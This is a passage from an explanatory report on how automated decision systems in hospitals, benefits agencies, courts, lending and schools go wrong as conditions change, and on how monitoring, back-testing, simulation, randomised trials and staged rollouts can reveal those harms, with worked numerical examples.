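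Developers who know a model is wrong still need data from the new conditions to correct it. Suppose a developer needs 200 new sepsis cases to retrain the alarm. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the developer needs records from 10,000 patients. A hospital that admits 500 patients a week would take 20 weeks to collect them, and the wave of infections might be over by then. Older records are plentiful, but they date from before the conditions changed.

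Organisations may keep using an old system after a better version is released. In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first. Replacing a system safely is also difficult once people depend on it. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues wanted to compare both versions fairly by running them without showing alerts to staff, but the hospitals needed the alerts to care for patients.

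In government, each change may require a new order to the contractor. Liss and Pradhan (2024) reported in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* that errors in these systems can take years to fix. Michigan's auditors warned in 2010 that the contractor had not passed on the knowledge the state needed to run the system itself. By then the original contract of about $70 million had grown by $50 million. The state says it can now operate the system independently, but Deloitte's latest contract runs until 2030.

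Staff may also know too little to override the software. Noon says that when she called the state, the workers knew nothing about the programme she had applied to. Her lawyer thinks caseworkers should not have to catch such errors. But until someone fixes the software, a caseworker who knows the programme can help an applicant fastest.

### When shared software adapts faster than people

Shared software can also be quicker to adapt, because one correction applies to every later case. In September 2024, a lobbyist for mental health services told Michigan that its system was enrolling disabled people in a plan that covered only family planning and sexual health. In January 2025, the state changed the software so that it must consider every other kind of coverage first. (The state says this was not to correct a system error.)

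People adapt to change at different speeds. If staff at 100 hospitals take between one and ten weeks after the new virus arrives to learn which fevers to worry about, and the average is 5.5 weeks, the hospitals have 550 weeks of poor decisions between them. If they all use the same alarm and the developer corrects it in three weeks, the total is 300 weeks. If the correction takes twelve weeks, the total is 1,200. Whether the shared alarm is better depends on how fast the developer corrects it and whether customers install the correction, which many of Epic's customers had not done.

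Pooling records can speed up learning too. A single hospital needed 20 weeks to collect 200 sepsis cases, but 24 hospitals of that size pooling their records would need less than a week. Pooling works best if the virus has the same effects everywhere. Where hospitals differ as much as those in the 2026 study, pooled data may produce a model that suits none of them especially well.

### Watching for drift

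Drift is a shift that builds up gradually, although people often use the word for any change that makes a model less accurate. An institution can watch for drift in three places, but watching any one of them can miss some of it.

A system's input data, such as patients' ages and temperatures, is available immediately, so a change in the mix of people shows up quickly. But many such changes do no harm, and a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome may not show up there at all. For example, when a legislature changes who qualifies for a benefit, the applications can look the same as before.

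Counting the system's decisions is just as quick. The share of patients with a sepsis alert more than doubled in 2020, and any hospital could have seen this from a daily total. But the count does not show whether patients are sicker or the model is wrong. It can also stay steady when something important has changed, as the match rate did in HMRC's child benefit programme.

Small institutions have trouble detecting even large changes. In the example of the alarm, a hospital with 50 patients normally has five or six alerts a day, and the virus raises this to ten or eleven. Even without the virus, a day with at least eleven alerts would occur by chance about once every six weeks, so the hospital needs several days to be sure. A vendor that sees the totals from many hospitals could detect the change on the first day, which is a good reason for vendors to monitor centrally and warn their customers.

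Only outcomes show whether a system's decisions were right, but outcomes come late and the system can influence them. For example, researchers usually count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so appear correct, while a patient whom nobody treats for sepsis never counts as a missed case. Wong and colleagues write that this problem has no standard solution. They found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely.

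Gradual change is easy to miss if each month's figures are compared only with the previous month's. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period. Spread over nine years, the increase in false alarms is less than one per 100 patients each year.

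Overall figures can also hide a problem that affects a small group, as the pooled hiring figures did. Michigan's disability lawyers heard about denials in Noon's programme from perhaps two or three people a month, too few to noticeably change a statewide denial rate. A monitor would have to follow each programme separately, and even then a few cases could look like chance variation.

### Handing decisions back to people

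When monitoring finds a problem, the usual fallback is to let people decide. The University of Michigan could do this easily in 2020 because doctors and nurses were already treating the patients and the alerts only advised them. In the earlier example, switching off the alarm ends 196 false alarms but also 16 correct ones, and some of the patients correctly flagged will get treatment later. Among sepsis cases that Epic's second version caught, its first warning typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The study did not measure deaths, so it is unknown whether those hours save lives.

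Switching to a fallback also doesn't undo commitments already made. Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy houses in October 2021, but two weeks later it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on houses it had agreed to buy but didn't yet own. People don't automatically know what to do in new conditions either, and in March 2020 most doctors had never seen a patient with COVID-19.

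A benefits agency may have nobody to take over if its software fails. If the software decides 100,000 cases a month and a caseworker needs half an hour for each, replacing it would take about 330 full-time staff. The agency could have caseworkers decide a random 2% of cases at all times, which would take about seven staff. This would keep those caseworkers in practice and let the agency compare their decisions with the software's. In an emergency, they could handle the most urgent cases and train others, but most applicants would still have to wait.

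## Can old records and simulations reveal these harms before release?

The easiest way to test a new rule is to run it on past cases and compare its decisions with what actually happened, which analysts call back-testing. It can take days instead of months, and nobody loses a benefit or a loan if the rule is bad. Australia's Department of Human Services could have tested Robodebt's income averaging this way, because its officers had already investigated thousands of discrepancies and established what people had earned. Running the averaging on those files would have shown how often it produced a debt that the person did not owe.

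Back-testing is harder when past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded, a problem known as selective labels. If a new lending rule would approve applicants whom the old one refused, the lender has no repayment records for those loans and has to estimate the repayments.

### A bail rule tested on 165,000 old cases

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, tested a bail rule on 165,000 non-violent cases from a large American city. Judges had released 69% of the defendants on a promise to return and set bail for the others, many of whom stayed in jail because they could not pay. About 13% of all defendants later missed a court date. The test had three steps, each using a different third of the cases:

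1. The researchers built the rule. It gives points for youth and for past missed court dates, and releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 19-year-old who has missed one date gets 14 points and faces bail, while a 55-year-old who has missed four gets 10 and goes free.
2. They fitted a model that estimates how likely each defendant is to miss court if released and if given bail.
3. They applied the rule to the remaining cases. Where it agreed with the judge, they counted what the defendant had really done. Where it disagreed, they used the model's estimate.

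Researchers estimated that the rule would release 84% of defendants, while the share who missed court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The rule did about as well as a complex model that used 64 facts about each case.

The result depends on the estimates for cases where the rule and the judge disagreed. These come from defendants with similar records whom a judge treated differently. But a judge who sets bail for one of two similar defendants may have noticed something that isn't in the records. If so, that defendant is riskier than estimated, and the back-test makes the rule look better than it is.

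### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Differences between judges offer a way to check. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants:

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 84 (12%) |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 126 (14%) |
| Difference | 200 | 42 (21%) |

The 200 additional people the lenient judge released account for 42 missed court dates, a rate of about 21%. A back-test using only people the strict judge released might have predicted 12%. The 21% figure assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. Kleinberg's team relied on the same kind of difference between judges in the New York bail study.

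Jung and colleagues repeated their back-test separately for each judge. Some judges had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, so most of the outcomes behind their estimates were observed. For other judges, more of the outcomes were predicted by the model. If unrecorded facts had distorted the model, the estimates should have differed between the two groups, but the estimated share of missed court dates was consistently about 12% to 14%.

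This method works only if cases reach the decision-makers more or less by chance. It also can't show how the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have behaved if released, so it can't test a rule that is more lenient than every judge. Finally, it depends on decision-makers disagreeing. Once a single model with a fixed threshold has decided every case for some years, recent records contain no lenient and strict decisions to compare, so a back-test of that model's successor will be less reliable than the back-test of the original was.

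### How strong would an unrecorded fact have to be?

Judges may know something the records don't contain, so another approach is sensitivity analysis, in which researchers calculate how much that information would have to matter to overturn the result.

Suppose 1,000 defendants look the same on paper. Judges release 700, of whom 105 (15%) miss court, and jail the other 300. A simple back-test of a rule that releases everyone predicts 150 missed dates. Now suppose that half of the defendants have no stable home, which judges notice but nobody records. This lowers their odds of release and raises their odds of missing court by the same factor. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4.)

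| Factor by which the fact changes both odds | Jailed defendants who would have missed court | Missed dates if everyone is released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 15% | 150 |
| 2 | 17% | 155 |
| 3 | 19% | 161 |
| 5 | 23% | 173 |
| 10 | 29% | 193 |

If the court would accept up to 170 missed dates, the unrecorded fact would have to change both odds more than fourfold to make the rule unacceptable. When Jung and colleagues ran this calculation on their real cases, a fact that doubled or halved the odds typically moved the estimate by half a percentage point, and one that tripled them usually moved it by no more than about one point.

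The analysis can't show whether a very influential unrecorded fact exists, because that takes knowledge of the court. Such a fact is easier to imagine in Harris County, where magistrates hear both sides, than in a court where judges decide from a written report.

### Simulating many rounds

Even with every missing outcome filled in, a back-test treats past cases as fixed. Jung and colleagues, for example, assume that the rule would not change which defendants come before the court. Srinivasan (2020) points out in *ML-fairness-gym* that loans change borrowers' credit scores, which then become part of later data, and that a set of old cases does not capture this feedback.

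A simulation can include such effects. The researcher specifies a population, a decision rule and a response, which is how people or their records change after a decision, and then runs many rounds. A small lending example could have these parts:

- The population is two groups of equal size, with average credit scores of 700 and 650.
- The rule is that the lender approves 60% of each group in every round.
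- The response depends on repayment. At a score of 700, 95% of borrowers repay, and this falls by one percentage point for every 10 points of score. Repaying moves a borrower's score 5% of the way to 800, while defaulting lowers it by 100 points.

For simplicity, the example gives every member of a group that group's average score. Approval rates are equal in every round, so the rule always passes a common test of fairness. But by round ten the average scores are 698 and 630, and the gap has grown from 50 points to 69. The gap grows because borrowers in the second group default more often, and each default lowers a score far more than a repayment raises it. Lower scores then lead to more defaults in the next round.

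Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption changed | Gap in round one | Gap in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 69 |
| Lender approves 40% of each group | 50 | 62 |
| Lender approves 80% of each group | 50 | 77 |
| Repayment falls half as fast with score | 50 | 52 |
| A default costs 20 points, not 100 | 50 | 45 |

The amount of lending affects how fast the gap grows, and a weaker link between scores and repayment nearly stops the growth. If the penalty for default is below about 40 points, the gap narrows, because a repayment raises a low score by more than a high one. So a developer who only guessed the penalty doesn't know whether the rule is harmful, but can tell that the actual penalty is the number to look up.

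Full simulations draw each repayment at random, so they need many runs. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) found that even two groups with equal advantages can drift apart by chance and then come together again, so a gap in one run may mean little. A very small advantage for one group was enough to keep them apart permanently.

### Two lending simulations that disagree

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google did much to establish this approach with *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). They took a lending problem that others had studied for a single step in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019) and simulated it over many steps. Two groups start with different credit scores. A repayment raises the borrower's score and a default lowers it. One bank only maximises profit, while the other must also approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, a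 condition known as equality of opportunity.

Srinivasan reports that the bank with the fairness condition sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. More of the group's members then defaulted, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. But the group also received many more loans, so whether it was worse off depends on whether loans or scores matter more.

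The simulation also showed that a bank can meet the condition at every step and still fail it overall. Suppose a bank approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in each group in the first year and 50% in the second. Group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank approves 100 of the 120 in group A but only 68 of the 120 in group B.

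Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, add something that the Google model left out, which is that people may stop applying. Their simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on real census data. People apply more often when their group is wealthier and when the lender has recently approved others in it. The lender is a program that learns by trial and error and takes these reactions into account. These are averages over ten runs:

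| Lender's goal | Profit | Final gap in average wealth | Men's gain in wealth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 million | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Profit and equality of opportunity | 7.4 million | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 4.9 million | 47 | 1.05 times |

Requiring equality of opportunity made little difference because the lender soon met the condition and from then on pursued only profit. Men started out wealthier, so they applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying, which doesn't show up in a measure of how the lender treats applicants. Aiming for equal wealth nearly closed the gap but reduced profit by about a third.

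The outcome depended heavily on how the goal was defined. When the lender aimed to raise the average wealth of whichever group was poorer, rather than to reduce the gap between the groups, it overshot, and women's wealth grew about ten times as much as men's.

The two simulations give different results for the lender that seeks only profit. In Google's version, it damages the disadvantaged group's credit scores less than the lender with the fairness condition does, while in Eutopia the two lenders are about equally harmful. Different assumptions about default help explain this. In Google's model, a default lowers the borrower's score, so generous lending can backfire. In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults is no poorer than before, so a loan can help an applicant but never hurt one. Eutopia is therefore a poor guide to whether a real lender should lend more freely, although its finding about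 people who stop applying doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Estimating people's response from past predictions

Simulating these harms requires an estimate of how strongly people respond to a model's predictions. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied when a developer can get this estimate from existing records. They proposed training a second model to predict the outcome from both the facts about a person and the old model's prediction. A lender could then enter a new model's predictions and see how many borrowers would default under that model before using it on anyone.

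The difficulty is that the old prediction usually follows exactly from the facts. If everyone with a certain file received the same predicted risk, and therefore the same interest rate, the records can't separate the effect of the file from the effect of the rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that no method can do so without further conditions, and they give three that would be enough:

- The old predictions contained some randomness, so that people with identical files received different ones.
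- The old model was more complicated than the real link between facts and outcomes. If that link is a straight line but the predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
- The old model sorted people into categories. If borrowers just above a risk threshold paid more interest and defaulted noticeably more often than those just below it, the interest rate probably explains the difference.

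The last two also require that the prediction's effect adds to the effect of the facts and does not depend on them. Otherwise, a comparison at the threshold provides little information about people far from it.

The researchers tested the method on US census data with simulated effects. It predicted outcomes under a new model well when any one of the conditions held, and even a little randomness was enough. When none held, using the old predictions made the forecasts worse. The method also became less reliable as the new model's predictions moved further from the old one's, so the researchers recommend small updates.

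Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an application to a school system that warns of pupils at risk of dropping out. If the warnings work, a pupil with a high predicted risk should be less likely to drop out than an identical pupil with a low one.

Lenders cannot easily create the randomness, because regulation prevents them from assigning interest rates by lottery. Few organisations keep the old predictions, though storing them costs little. The method also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else and that the mix of applicants stays the same. It would therefore miss the women in Eutopia who stopped applying, and any effect that arises only when a whole community receives different predictions at once.

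Some newer papers get further by making stronger assumptions. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that a developer can calculate a model's error after release from the training data if they know the form of people's response to the model, though finding that form is much of the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) derives limits on how badly a model can do across all German job centres after officials have tried it in some of them.

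### How much data a small effect needs

A developer can also find out whether predictions affect outcomes before training any model, by giving people random predictions and comparing the results. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many people this takes. If *s* is the sum of the outcome rates in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them, each group needs about 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²) people. Suppose 10% of borrowers labelled safe default:

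| Default rate of borrowers labelled risky | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 98 |
| 12% | 1,880 |
| 11% | 7,219 |

These numbers are too low for a dependable test. At these sizes, an average result just reaches the usual threshold of significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, each group would have to be about twice as large.

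Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended clothes at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position had a tiny effect on whether shoppers in the men's section clicked, and the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000 records. A small effect on each person can matter when a system covers millions of people, but a developer with a few hundred test cases could not detect it.

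The basic test compares overall rates, so it can also miss effects that cancel out. If a label raises defaults by five percentage points in one group and lowers them by five in another of the same size, the overall rate doesn't change.

### The case against relying on simulation

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) ask how anyone could verify the results of a newer kind of simulation, in which language models play the people. Usually only one of the simulated policies takes effect, so there are no real outcomes to compare with the results for the others. The simulated people may also behave like stereotypes. For marginalised groups, even the historical record is a poor check, because it is partly a product of discriminatory policy.

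They also object to how institutions use the results. Once a forecast is in the official record, later models may use it as an established baseline, even if its makers called it provisional. A question about who should get what can start to look like a technical one that only the modellers can answer. An accurate simulation can also be used for harmful purposes. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services or more effective deportations.

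Luo and colleagues accept simulation, but they want the people being simulated to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure. They also want someone other than the sponsor to check the results, and they want affected people to be able to contest them.

The objection about validity applies to simpler simulations too. In the lending example, whether the gap grew or shrank depended on a guessed penalty. *Equal Improvability* (2022) reports that several fairness rules increased long-run inequality in simulations that assumed rejected people improve less afterwards. Pagan and colleagues criticize simulation studies for using ad hoc models whose assumptions cannot be compared. Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Visibility Allocation Systems* that real systems also change often, so a finding may concern a version no longer in use.

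She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, offer the best reply, which is that a simulation doesn't have to forecast correctly to be useful. Their tool runs a simulation under many combinations of assumptions and design choices, then measures how much each one contributes to differences in long-run unfairness. Developers can then spend their time on the few that matter. The researchers tried it on three systems:

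| System | Combinations | What mattered most | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 768 | Whether the lender sought only profit or also equality of opportunity | 77% |
| Risk scores for opioid patients | 168 | Which of two types of model produced the score | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | How much crime police discovered outside the predicted hot spots | 69% |

The policing result is especially useful because it points to something a police department can try to measure and change. It is also consistent with the urn model, in which reports from outside the patrolled district limited the feedback loop.

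The loan result shows the limits of this reply. In She and colleagues' model, the lender that sought only profit produced much less long-run unfairness, the opposite of what one would expect from Eutopia. They varied the numbers in their model widely, but none of the 768 combinations allowed for discouraged people who stop applying, so the tests could not show how much that behavior matters.

The ranking also depends on the measure of harm. The penalty for default explained only about 1% of the variation in their study, where the measure was the gap in approval rates. In the example above, the penalty decided the outcome, but the measure was the gap in scores, and approval rates were equal throughout.

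### What each method can detect

The methods differ in which of the harms described so far they can find before release:

| Source of harm | Back-test | Simulation | Estimate from past predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that reinforce themselves | No, because past records don't react to the new rule | Yes, if the designer includes the loop | One step of the loop |
| Facts that the model leaves out | Sometimes; sensitivity analysis shows how much one could matter | Only if someone already suspects them | No |
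| Many organisations making the same errors | Yes, if their models can score the same people | Yes, but the result depends on how applicants are assumed to differ | No |
| Rules that don't bend when conditions change | Only for changes that have happened before | Only for changes that someone imagines | No |

Omitted facts are the hardest to find. An ordinary back-test would miss the error in the asthma rule, and a simulation built from the same records would repeat it. Sensitivity analysis helps only if someone suspects that intensive care matters.

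Developers can use records from a past upheaval to test how a rigid rule performs when conditions change. For example, a hospital could train a sepsis alarm on patients from before March 2020 and run it on later patients. That would show how well the alarm works after one new virus arrives, but not how well it would work after the next one or after a change in the law.

Back-testing works best for finding shared errors, because finding them requires no theory of how people behave. But it requires access to many organisations' models, as in the pymetrics study. An employer that tests only its own model can't know whether its competitors would reject the same people.

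## What do trials and gradual release show, and what do they miss?

An institution has to use live cases to learn how staff and the public will respond to a new system, because old records can't show this. The safest way to begin is silent running, in which the system scores each case as it arrives but nobody sees or acts on the scores.

Silent running reveals practical faults that a back-test misses. A hospital's old files may list a blood test under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the result reached the computer four hours later. A back-test would use the result straight away, but a live system would have to score the patient without it for those four hours. A silent run also shows how many alerts a day the staff would have to answer. It is the hospital's last chance to measure accuracy before the scores can affect treatment, and so distort the outcomes.

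A silent run can also uncover facts that the model lacks, if the staff's decisions reveal them. In the missed-appointments example, caseworkers who phoned would learn that a claimant was in hospital and keep paying, while the software would have stopped the benefits. Someone who read a sample of these disagreements would soon find the reason. The asthma rule would still pass, because a silent run can't show what happens once people act on the scores.

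### Two trials in court

A randomised trial can show what difference a system makes, because chance decides which cases get it and the two groups are otherwise alike on average. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such trials should become standard, since a score has an effect only if it changes somebody's decision. The paper recommends measuring separately how the score affects decisions and how the decisions affect outcomes. For example, if judges ignore a good score, the court can present it differently, but if they follow it and nothing improves, the court may need better options than bail or release.

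Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. If the number was even, court staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment. This score uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and it comes with a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signed promise. If the number was odd, the judge decided without it. The first year of the trial produced these results for people's first arrests:

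| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score made little difference overall, although with groups of this size the trial could easily have missed a change of three or four percentage points in the release rate.

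Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the data to ask whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the score. Selective labels make this difficult, but randomisation provides a way round the problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom *S* would stay out of trouble if released. The other numbers are also invented:

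- Without the score, the judge releases 750 people, and 200 of them commit a crime. The judge's mistakes are those 200 plus the harmless people who got bail, who number *S* − 550. That makes *S* − 350.
- With the score, the judge releases 740 people, and 195 of them commit a crime. The mistakes are 195 plus *S* − 545, which is again *S* − 350.

Nobody knows *S*, but chance makes it about the same in both groups, so it drops out of the comparison.

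In the real data, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made about as many mistakes. Following every recommendation automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. By contrast, Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in another city did worse than the software. Those judges usually decided from a written report, while the Dane County judge held a hearing and sometimes learned about a defendant's job or family. That may explain part of the difference in results, but the two studies also measured mistakes differently.

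A newer trial of the same score covers 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that judges imposed cash bail against the score's advice in 52.7% of cases when they had not seen the score and in 46.1% when they had. From their figures, the share of defendants released without bail was 18.3% in the group without the score and 23.6% in the group with it. Within two years, about 16% of defendants in the group without the score and 17% in the group with it were arrested again, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

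The score thus brought judges about six points closer to its recommendations in both states, but the results for defendants differed. Utah's judges had been much harsher than the recommendations, so moving closer to them meant more releases. In Dane County, the judge was already more lenient than the recommendations, and the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. A court therefore can't rely on another court's trial to predict how the score would affect its own release rate.

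Both analyses assume that showing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. But a judge who has read hundreds of printouts may learn what the score penalises and apply it in cases without one. That would make decisions in the two groups of cases more alike and hide part of the score's effect. The Dane County researchers report a check that supports their assumption. A court could avoid the problem by randomising judges instead of cases, but it would need many judges.

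### Warnings in Wisconsin schools

Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can sometimes use a threshold instead. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System labels pupils in grades 5 to 8 as at low, moderate or high risk of not graduating on time. The state advises schools to help the high-risk group first. Pupils just either side of a threshold are nearly identical but have different labels, so *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares how many on each side graduated.

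The predictions ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk. It is less clear whether the labels helped anyone. Labelling a pupil high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12. The system scored about 215,000 pupils over four years, but this estimate depends on the 1,888 who were very close to the threshold. It also doesn't show what the label did for pupils at much higher risk.

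Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have chosen pupils just as well using only facts about their schools and districts. One in ten of the state's dropouts came from five schools. An evaluation should therefore compare a system with the best simple alternative as well as with no system.

They also cite two randomised trials of early warning systems. In one, covering 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. The other, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Liu and colleagues mention a more successful six-year trial at Georgia State University, where advice guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. That trial tested the advice and the data together, so the gain can't be credited to prediction alone. They also describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received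 software that suggested the best job programme for each client, but mostly ignored it.

The threshold comparison can also show a benefit when the label has only moved help from one pupil to another. Suppose a counsellor has time for 20 pupils and uses the labels to choose them. A pupil who just gets the high-risk label then takes a place that would otherwise have gone to one who just misses it. If the first graduates and the second drops out, the label appears beneficial, even though the counsellor has helped the same number of pupils as before.

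### When one person's gain is another's loss

Interference occurs when treating one person changes the outcome of another. It can make a small trial badly misleading about full adoption.

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people compete for 500 jobs, and a new tool improves the applications of those who use it. Each person's chance of getting a job is proportional to their weight, which is 1 without the tool and 2 with it. If 100 people use the tool, the weights add up to 1,100, so each user has about a 91% chance (500 × 2 / 1,100) and everyone else has about a 45% chance.

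| People using the tool | Users who get a job | Others who get a job | Gain that a trial would report | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | – | 500 |
| 100 | 91% | 45% | 45 points | 500 |
| 250 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 500 |
| 500 | 67% | 33% | 33 points | 500 |
| 750 | 57% | 29% | 29 points | 500 |
| 1,000 | 50% | – | – | 500 |

In a trial where 100 of 1,000 people use the tool, the users' chance is 45 points higher than the non-users'. Most of that gap comes from the users' chance rising from 50% to 91%. The rest comes from the other 900 people, whose chance fell by about 5 points each. If all 1,000 use the tool, everyone's chance returns to 50%, and everyone has paid for it. The trial's result is accurate when only a few people use the tool, but it doesn't hold when everyone does.

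People can also compete for staff time. Raji and colleagues warn that many alerts can make staff less responsive, especially when staff are short of time. Suppose a ward's nurses can answer ten alerts a day and a new alarm would produce 16. A trial that switches on the alarm for a random half of the patients produces eight alerts, and the nurses answer them all. After full release, six alerts a day go unanswered. Randomising whole wards would have revealed the overload, because nurses in the wards with the alarm would have received all 16 alerts.

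### Varying the share of people treated

A trial of the job tool needs to compare places where different shares of people use it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, made this kind of comparison for a French programme that paid private agencies to help unemployed young graduates find work. The agencies used counsellors, not an automated system, but competition for jobs would affect both in the same way.

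The researchers took 235 areas, each served by one public employment office, and sorted them into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, chance decided which area would offer the programme to none of its eligible job seekers, which to 25%, and which to 50%, 75% or all of them. Chance then decided which individuals would get the offer. This allows three comparisons:

- People who got the offer can be compared with their neighbours who did not, as in an ordinary trial.
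- Those neighbours can be compared with people in areas without the programme, which reveals any harm to them.
- Areas where everyone got the offer can be compared with areas where nobody did, which shows the effect of full adoption.

After eight months, unemployed people who got the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to have a long-term job, which would have counted as a success in an ordinary trial. But the neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in areas without the programme. The net gain was therefore about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes, even the advantage over neighbours had disappeared after twelve months.

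The evidence of harm to neighbours is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and it came mainly from men, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. Displacement isn't inevitable. Crépon and colleagues cite earlier research on a British youth employment programme and an experiment in an online job market that found little sign of it.

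The researchers also could not confirm that the losses grew as the share of people offered help rose. Only 19% of young job seekers in the relevant occupations were eligible, so raising the share from 25% to 75% added offers for fewer than one competitor in ten. Most people who got the offer never took it up, which weakened the contrast further. In July 2008, the ministry announced a counselling scheme that was more profitable for the agencies, and they all but stopped running the experimental one. Some people in the comparison group also entered the new scheme, so the researchers had to leave out the last groups of job seekers.

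Such trials are expensive because their ability to detect an effect depends more on the number of areas than on the number of people. Suppose employment rates in different towns typically lie about five percentage points from the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss, a researcher would need about 98 towns with the programme and 98 without it, however many people live in each. Testing five different shares would take 490 towns. Matching similar towns, as in France, reduces the number needed, but few institutions have hundreds of separate areas to work with.

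### Designing a gradual release

In a gradual release, an institution extends the system in steps and checks the results of each step before taking the next. If it chooses at random which offices start using the system first, it can compare them with those still waiting. An outside event, such as a recession, then affects both groups and is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the system.

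HMRC's case shows that the results of one step are a guide to the next only if the process stays the same. If an institution replaces experienced staff with new recruits or rewrites a letter, it should return to a small scale to test the new version.

How an institution chooses the people in each step matters as much as how many it chooses. Suppose ten separate towns each have 1,000 job seekers and 500 jobs, and an institution has 1,000 copies of the tool to hand out. Giving 100 copies to each town produces an apparent gain of 45 points. Giving all 1,000 to one town shows no gain, which is the correct result for full adoption. It also tests whether the town's staff can handle the calls and appeals that full use will bring. The method requires towns to be reasonably separate. In France, only 17% of eligible young people who found work had moved to get it.

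An institution also needs to measure harm to people whom the system treats wrongly, and to decide beforehand how much harm would make it stop. Suppose a benefits agency will tolerate one wrong suspension in ten. It decides to stop if it finds 30 or more among the first 200 suspensions, or 125 or more among the next 1,000:

| True share of wrong suspensions | Chance of stopping after 200 cases | Chance of stopping after the next 1,000 |
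|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | under 1% |
| 15% | 53% | 99% |
| 20% | 97% | almost 100% |

The first step catches a serious fault but may miss a moderate one, so the agency should not go straight from 200 cases to everyone. It must also wait at each step until it knows which suspensions were wrong. HMRC's later cap of 50 new cases a week, for example, leaves time for this. The agency should set the limits in advance because managers have a reason to explain away bad results once savings start to arrive. A rule based only on savings would let the release continue even if half the suspensions were wrong.

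Overall limits can still miss harm to a small group. If 2% of claimants are in hospital and the software wrongly suspends all of them, the first 200 cases will include about four of these suspensions. That is far below the limit of 30, so someone should read every wrong suspension in the early steps and look for a common cause. Rarer faults may not appear at all. If a fault affects one person in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that a step of 200 cases will include no one affected.

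After the last step, the agency can keep a comparison group by leaving a random 5% of cases on the old process. If results worsen in both groups, the cause probably lies outside the system. The system's decisions haven't shaped this group's records, so the agency can also use them for retraining and for monitoring drift. But some people will get the worse process, whichever it turns out to be. A random 5% within each office also can't reveal interference, because those people live alongside the other 95%. To detect it, the agency would have to keep whole areas on the old process.

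### Harms that still escape

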